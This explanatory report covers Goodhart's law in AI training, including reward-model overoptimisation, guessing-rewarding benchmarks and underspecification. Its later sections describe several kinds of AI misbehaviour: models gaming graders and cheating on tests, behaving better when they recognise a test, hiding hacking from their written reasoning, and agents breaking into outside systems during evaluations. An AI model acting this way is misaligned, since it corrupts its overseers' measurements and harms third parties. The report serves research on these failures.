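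*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles. For one base model, a loss that trained only on tokens the model already considered likely gave the best score after fine-tuning and the worst after reinforcement learning. Pass@k did not always rank the models correctly either. Kang and colleagues had varied the data and the number of epochs, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied the fine-tuning loss, which may change how a model responds to reinforcement learning in ways that pass@k does not capture.

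Qu found that pass@64 can also miss rare successes. Qu fine-tuned three small models on two separate operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. All three models then performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined the two, even with 64 tries per problem.

Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached a pass@1 of 0.48. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which was enough for it to start learning. When Qu first fine-tuned the models on 100 examples of combined operations, all three solved some of the held-out problems, and reinforcement learning then improved all three substantially.

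Developers who use pass@k for this purpose should therefore measure it on the problems they will use for reinforcement learning as well as on a benchmark. They also need to allow for lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks answers at random is almost certain to be right at least once in 64 tries, so its pass@64 would be close to 1.

Because no score is reliable in every setting, developers often start reinforcement learning from several checkpoints and compare the results, which takes a lot of compute. Kang and colleagues suggest a procedure that takes less. Developers first discard checkpoints that have both a low score and a high validation loss, then rank the rest by pass@k. To forecast the final score itself, they can run reinforcement learning on a few checkpoints and use the results to calibrate predictions for the others.

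## Why a proxy and its goal separate under optimisation

Developers choose a proxy because it usually rises and falls with the goal. Strong optimisation can break that relation, even if it held for every model they had examined before. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people rely on it for control. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

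### Four mechanisms

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy and its goal can separate under optimisation. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. All four could affect the hospital's scan-flagging model.

Regressional Goodhart arises because the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. The hospital's labels record one radiologist's opinion of each scan, including any mistakes. The model with the highest F1 probably matches some of those mistakes by luck, so its F1 will be slightly too high as a measure of how well it finds urgent scans.

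In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Raising recall helps patients at first, because more of the urgent scans move up the list. But if the software flags almost every scan, recall is close to 1 and the radiologists are back to reading the list in its original order.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Hospitals with plenty of staff may both report scans quickly and treat patients quickly. Software that speeds up reporting adds no staff, so treatment may not start any sooner, as in the English X-ray trial.

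In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy. If the software also reads the request form, doctors may learn which words move a patient up the list and start using them for everyone.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to handle, since developers can discount a high score for the noise it probably contains. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

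### When the error is normally distributed

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a simple model, M = G + X, where M is the metric, G the goal and X the error. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. For any number k, the covariance of G − kM with M is

Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(X)).

This is zero when k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)). For normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so with this k the average of G − kM is zero at every value of M. The expected goal for a candidate that scores m is therefore

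E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)).

With equal variances, the expected goal is half the score. If both variances are 1 and developers keep the best of N candidates, the averages are:

| Candidates | Metric of the winner | Goal of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Selecting harder on the metric keeps improving the goal, although the winner's true value is only half its score. The same effect inflates validation scores in hyperparameter searches. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and note that if this were the only mechanism, the goal could never fall as the metric rose.

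### When the error has a heavy tail

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose a score is the sum of a goal value and an error. If both are standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a goal value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a goal value of 0 and an error of 10. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and exceeds 10 once in 1,000 cases, almost every score above 10 comes from a huge error and an ordinary goal value, because a normal goal value exceeds 5 only once in 3.5 million cases.

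A case with exact answers shows the effect on selection. Let the goal be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the error be at least 0.1 and exceed x with probability (0.1/x)³. The metric looks excellent before selection, with a correlation of 0.96 with the goal. If developers keep only candidates that score at least m, the average goal is:

| Minimum score m | Share kept | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
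| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Above m = 1.1, the average goal is m / (2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5, the value for a random choice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong when further optimisation harms the goal, as it does here, and weak when further optimisation just stops helping. An exponentially distributed error produces the weak form. The expected amount by which such an error exceeds a given level is the same however high that level is, so a stricter threshold no longer changes the mix of goal values. With the same error variance as in the table, the average goal value would level off at 0.91.

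They also suggest, as a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, that selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, the rule would allow keeping the top 14% but not the top 1%. In the example, the rule sets the limit at 30%, but the goal keeps improving until the selected share falls to about 8%, so the rule is rough and cautious.

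### When the error depends on the goal

These calculations assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If G and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the expected goal at high scores is close to m times

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(X) + 2c).

Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error, which makes this factor positive for every possible c, so optimisation keeps improving the goal. They call this case benign because the improvement continues even as the correlation between metric and goal among the top candidates falls to zero.

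If the error varies more than the goal, the factor can be negative. For example, if the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so each extra point on the metric lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. But such a metric also ranks ordinary candidates in the wrong order, so a simple check against the goal would reveal the problem before anyone optimised the metric.

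Such a check would miss the damage that light-tailed errors can do when they are not normal. Suppose a reward model scores summaries correctly between 0 and 1, except that one summary in 1,000 is worthless but contains a phrase that earns it a 1. The error never exceeds 1, so it has no heavy tail. The average true quality of the summary chosen by best-of-N is 0.999^N × N / (N + 1). It rises to 0.94 at N = 31, then falls to 0.37 at N = 1,000 and almost to zero at N = 10,000.

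Heavy tails and dependence together can be worse. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors tend to accompany low goal values, and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter error tail lowers the goal at a given high score but also makes that score rarer. These two effects cancel, so under very strict selection the average goal roughly equals the share of candidates kept, however heavy the tail is.

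El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average value of the goal falls without limit as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its upper tail is heavier for worse outcomes.

### Measured overoptimisation curves

Stiennon and colleagues had seen people's ratings of summaries fall while the reward model's score rose, but mapping the whole curve would have required a very large number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used its labels on pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised responses against a proxy and measured the gold score.

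They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised model to the original. For best-of-N, this divergence has a simple formula. If a response scores higher than a fraction u of all responses, best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen responses gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The gold score followed the curve d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.3, it looks like this:

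| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gold score peaks near N = 43 and is about a fifth lower by N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b ln d). Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to the safe limit for the other. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for a language model with 6 billion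 parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. A reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and keep favouring length after it stops helping. They doubted that their models could use adversarial strategies and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

The experiment also does not measure any gap between the gold model and real human judgement. Reward models tend to have similar errors, so a proxy's scores may be closer to a gold model's than to people's.

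Later tests extended the result but did not fill that gap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the exact formula is uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, they proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

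σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M here is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL of about ln(pM), further optimisation has little left to gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Data raise this limit very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

Their experiment used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear function of ln M explained 99.0%, so the data support slow growth more firmly than the square root. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and larger datasets covered more. Some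 of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts.

### A geometric account and a stopping rule

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the decline geometrically for systems with a finite number of states and actions. It describes a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point, and together the possible points fill a solid shape with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the shape.

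Suppose only two frequencies, x and y, can change. The proxy reward is x + y and the true reward is x − y/2, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 72° apart. Starting from zero, training raises x and y equally, and at x = y = 1 the true reward has risen to 0.5. If x cannot go above 1, training can then raise the proxy only by raising y. At y = 3 the proxy reward is 4 and the true reward is −0.5. Raising the proxy also raised the true reward until the policy reached its limit on x.

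The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the true reward and the proxy, and φ the angle between the proxy and the current direction of movement. The angle between the true reward and the direction of movement is then at most θ + φ, so the true reward must still be rising while this sum is below 90°. The rule stops training once the sum reaches 90°. In the example, θ is 72°, and φ changes from 0° to 45° when x reaches its limit. The sum rises from 72° to 117° at that point, so the rule stops training at the right moment.

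Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average.

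The rule loses this much reward because it guards against the worst possible true reward. If the true reward in the example were y − x/2, it would be just as far from the proxy. Raising y would then improve the true reward, but the rule would still stop at the same point. Developers also need a reliable upper limit on θ, which is difficult to establish for a goal they cannot write down.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default under heavy optimisation. The tail theorems support a weaker conclusion, since they allow anything from steady improvement to unlimited harm, depending on the error. Developers can compare the proxy with fresh human ratings during training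 and stop when the ratings fall, but this works only if people notice the decline before it does lasting damage.

### The 2026 catastrophe theorem

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers what happens when a very capable agent maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. It compares the result with two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. This agent is useless but fairly harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over and stays there. The second is an agent that knows its environment thoroughly but maximises an arbitrary reward, and it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between these baselines.

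Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(v, w).

Here v is the safety threshold, and w is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half the standard deviation of that reward. KL(v, w) is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no variables whose probabilities of "yes" are v and w. The quantity p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome.

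With v = 0.5 and w = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. The factor 1/p is so large because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so has to identify safe ones for a huge range of circumstances. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so preference data alone would require at least 4 billion comparisons. But language models also learn about human preferences from enormous amounts of text, so a large number of bits is not necessarily out of reach.

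The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible would reveal nothing about another that differs in a single detail. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version in which outcomes in the same group have equal rewards. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group, but they argue that this helps little because similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

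That argument works if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group has 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent 1% chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 99.996% of the time, and the factor 1/p falls from 100 to about 1. The size of the bound therefore depends on whether safe outcomes form broad classes that a capable agent can nearly always reach, such as those in which it leaves the power grid running and accepts correction, and the theorem doesn't show whether they do.

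It also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can achieve, that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and that the agent maximises it. Most current models stop training well before they maximise their proxy, and then run with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems can be dangerous in the same way.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the harmless baseline if optimisation is weak enough. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and a suitable level of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

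### KL penalties, reward ensembles and fresh feedback

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimisation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. A model can leave nearly all its responses unchanged and very occasionally produce one with an enormous score. Suppose the probability of a score above x is x⁻³ for a heavy tail and e⁻ˣ for an exponential one. Each row below raises the average score by about 10:

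| Score of the rare response | How often the model gives it | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the penalty for the same gain in proxy score shrinks towards zero, while the average quality of the responses hardly changes. Relaxing the penalty keeps improving quality when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality.

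Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for high-scoring text, they found only modest scores on extremely unlikely text. Using the best of this text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This makes the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for those models. But they doubt that the error is independent of quality in practice, and without independence a light tail does not guarantee a good result.

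In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It kept the model at a lower KL but did not improve the gold score at any given KL, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A penalty may therefore keep a model from going past the peak gold score without raising that peak.

Reward ensembles combine several reward models to make the proxy more accurate. In the normal example with equal variances, averaging four models with independent errors raises the expected goal from half the score to 80% of it. If half the error variance is common to all the models, averaging four raises it only to 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. Taking the lowest score instead of the average helps against responses that only some of the models score too highly, much as training on two metrics prevented the collapse in translation,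 but not against responses that all of them score too highly. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or cautious scoring reduced overoptimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found that ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking.

Developers can also update the reward model with new human ratings collected during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as robust as the first and that the distances add up. New ratings give the reward model examples of the unusual responses that optimisation has produced, which addresses the extremal problem, but they can't correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

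## Behaviour that a flawed or incomplete measure teaches

A measure can teach the wrong behaviour even without extreme optimisation. The scoring rule may give the most points to the wrong act, or several different behaviours may score the same on the data. A model may also find a way to get a high score without doing the task.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to pretraining and argue that they persist because of how models are usually graded.

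Pretraining pushes a model to match the distribution of its training text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the base model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would match the text very badly.

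Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may still score that answer below one containing a hallucination.

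When developers use the same rule as a reward, it directly trains the model to guess more on balance. Suppose GRPO samples 16 responses to a question, of which two are right, six are wrong and eight are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, and the wrong answers and the "I don't know" responses all score 0, so they are equally far below it. Training makes both less likely and the right guesses more likely.

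Subtracting points for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p).

This is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set c / (1 + c) equal to t, which gives

c = t / (1 − t).

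Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always guesses when it doesn't know, so it gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average. The other says "I don't know" to those 40 questions.

| Confidence required, t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
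| 0.20 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

At t = 0.20, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining, as it should, because a 25% chance of being right is above the threshold. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) In the GRPO example, a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward to −0.25, so "I don't know" scores above average and training makes it more likely.

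Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. One model can then do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated level. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores best under some penalties, while one that rarely declines scores best under others. The researchers also want developers to change the established benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests, because a model that does well on a separate test can still score worse than others on all the benchmarks that determine its ranking.

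Kalai and colleagues support their case with theory and a survey of benchmarks, but they report no experiment in which a new scoring rule produced a more honest model. The penalty also helps only if the model can judge its own chance of being right, and somebody has to choose t. They acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs between applications and users.

Language models still guess confidently. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the questions left out what they were referring to, and models pointed out the missing context or stated an assumption in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these. These figures do not establish that grading causes confident guessing.

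### A reward that ignored the answer

Scoring can also favour saying nothing. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a weighted sum of three features: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. It didn't depend on whether the answer was right, or on whether there was one. On 320 test questions, the results were:

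| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a yes-or-no answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right answers, share of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right answers, share of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

Almost all of the fall in accuracy comes from missing answers. Accuracy rose on the questions the model did answer, but this is weak evidence that it kept its legal ability, because it answered only about 35 questions, and accuracy on answered questions fell on a smaller test set.

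Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to this reward, but they assume that adding an answer leaves the three features unchanged. Under that assumption, a long response with an answer earns just as much as one without, so answering is also optimal. The length limit is probably why the model left out the answer. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words, which is more than the limit allowed. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, so it no longer fitted once responses grew to fill the limit. Sahoo and Shenk therefore cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or merely ran out of room. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. They also trained only one model, with one random seed.

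They also tracked a score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. The test results work out to about 0.10 points per question before training and 0.03 after. The score fell much less than accuracy because the original model was right only a little more than half the time, so leaving questions unanswered lost it few points. A law firm that wanted an answer to every question would find the trained model far worse.

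The obvious fix is to add a large enough reward for correct answers. On the original measure, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 and a typical response late in training scored about 1.0, so a short correct answer would need a bonus of more than 2 points to score as well. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest penalising a missing answer, asking for the answer first, and capping the length reward below the token limit. They did not test any of these changes.

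### Equal scores, different behaviour

A scoring rule can be right about every case in the data without determining what the model learns. Suppose a simple scan model has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the scan contains a lesion and −1 if it doesn't. The second, x₂, is 1 if the scan came from the emergency department's scanner and −1 if it came from the routine one. In the training data, every scan with a lesion is urgent and came from the emergency scanner, and every other scan is harmless and came from the routine one, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal.

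With a logit of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slopes of cross-entropy are (p − y)x₁ and (p − y)x₂. These are also equal, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights stays wherever the random starting values put it:

| | Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Final weights | Probability for a typical urgent scan | Probability for an urgent scan from the routine scanner |
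|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1.5, −1.5 | 3.5, 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Run B | −1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Run A mostly learned to detect lesions, and run B mostly learned to detect the scanner. Both models have the same loss, accuracy and F1 on validation scans from the same hospital, so no criterion computed on those scans can be used to pick the better model. Researchers call this underspecification.

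D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2020. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random seeds. The models in each set had nearly identical scores on ordinary held-out data, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or eye images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

In 2022, Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed the equivalent failure in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent played a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles competently but used its skills for the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The reward had been correct on every training level, but going to the coin and going to the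 end had earned the same reward.

Larger models can still learn the wrong one of two behaviours that earn the same reward. OpenAI gives the example of an X-ray classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took the image instead of the disease, and treats reward-seeking in language models as a related case. In training, the behaviour the designers intend is usually also the one the grader rewards, just as the coin was usually at the end of the level. When Højmark and colleagues separated the two behaviours, the late o3 checkpoint mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards.

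A test for cheating can be underspecified. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offers an obvious dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. A low cheating rate on tests that a model can recognise may therefore mean that the model seldom cheats, or only that it seldom cheats when it recognises a test. peralice did the work in a couple of days, measured this effect in a single environment, and calls the findings very tentative.

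The usual remedy is to train on cases where the candidate behaviours lead to different results. In the scan example, an urgent scan from the routine scanner has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The two slopes have opposite signs, so the training step raises the weight on the lesion and lowers the weight on the scanner. Enough such scans would correct run B. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin much less often when they had moved it in even a small share of the training levels. Developers can also use a stress test to choose among models with equal validation scores.

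Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the right thing to vary. A researcher who suspects that a coin's position matters can easily move it, but building a training environment that a capable language model cannot distinguish from real use is much harder.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

In programming tasks, developers often reward a model when its code passes automated tests. The tests cover only some cases, so code that handles just those cases can pass without solving the problem. A model that can act on its environment may also be able to find the expected answers or interfere with how its code is checked. The term "reward hacking" covers all of these behaviours.

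Training can turn a rare shortcut into a habit, especially when the honest route is hard. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does. Its honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Developers keep only the passing attempts, train the model to produce more like them, and repeat. If the pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by ten:

| Honest attempts that pass | Cheating at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
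|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Reinforcement learning on the same reward also favours cheating. The model should learn to pass more often without cheating as training continues, which reduces the advantage of cheating, but that advantage remains if the task is too hard or its tests are faulty.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, in rare cases during training, Google's model tried to game its grading. The accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over that run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26%, while the model mentioned hacking less in its written reasoning, which was also under training pressure.

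A grader can also be wrong. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 met a training problem whose published answer it knew was incorrect. The model suspected that the grader would reward the published answer anyway, and reasoned about whether to give that answer or the true one.

Learning to cheat on some tasks may also affect a model's behaviour on others. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

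Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a failure of operational security, and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A reward that counts only task completion could teach that willingness, but we cannot tell from the incidents alone whether it did.

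### How often current models cheat

Measured rates differ enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison in December 2026 with results for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the method as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's report on it:

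| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the scenarios, which can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly, to include crossing boundaries. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

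The measured cheating rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. Gray Swan reports the same rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but peralice, using a different benchmark, measured about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating on peralice's benchmark came from two environments. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. All but one model cheated, and pass rates were up to five times too high as a result. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another test of hacking skills. The models, the tasks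 and the thoroughness of the audit can all affect these rates, so differences between audits are weak evidence of a trend.

Reports from everyday use show that the problem also occurs outside laboratories. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. These figures don't show how often it happens, because nobody has verified the complaints and the number of tasks that went well is unknown.

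### Better graders and clearer instructions

A better grader removes the advantage of cheating. In the example above, training favours cheating only while it passes more often than honest work. The grader therefore has to catch more than 90% of cheats if honest attempts pass 10% of the time, but only just over 10% if honest attempts pass 90% of the time. Giving the model tasks it can do thus reduces the advantage of cheating, as improving the tests does.

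In reinforcement learning, developers can also subtract points for a detected cheat, much as Kalai and colleagues would for a wrong answer. With a pass rate of h for honest work and a penalty of c, cheating stops paying when the grader catches a share greater than

(1 − h) / (1 + c).

For h = 0.1, a penalty of one point lowers the share of cheats the grader must catch from 90% to 45%. But the penalty also applies to honest work that the grader wrongly flags, and undetected cheats still earn the full reward.

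Hidden test cases for code can help, just as a second metric helped Yan and colleagues' translation models, because a program that handles only the visible cases will fail the hidden ones.

Developers can also change the instructions. Kouremetis tried this on finished models, without further training. One prompt told them to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the solution. A stricter one listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even with the strictest wording, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more. The models that still cheated relied less on searching the web and more on probing the test system.

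## Training on a behaviour test or keeping it for checking

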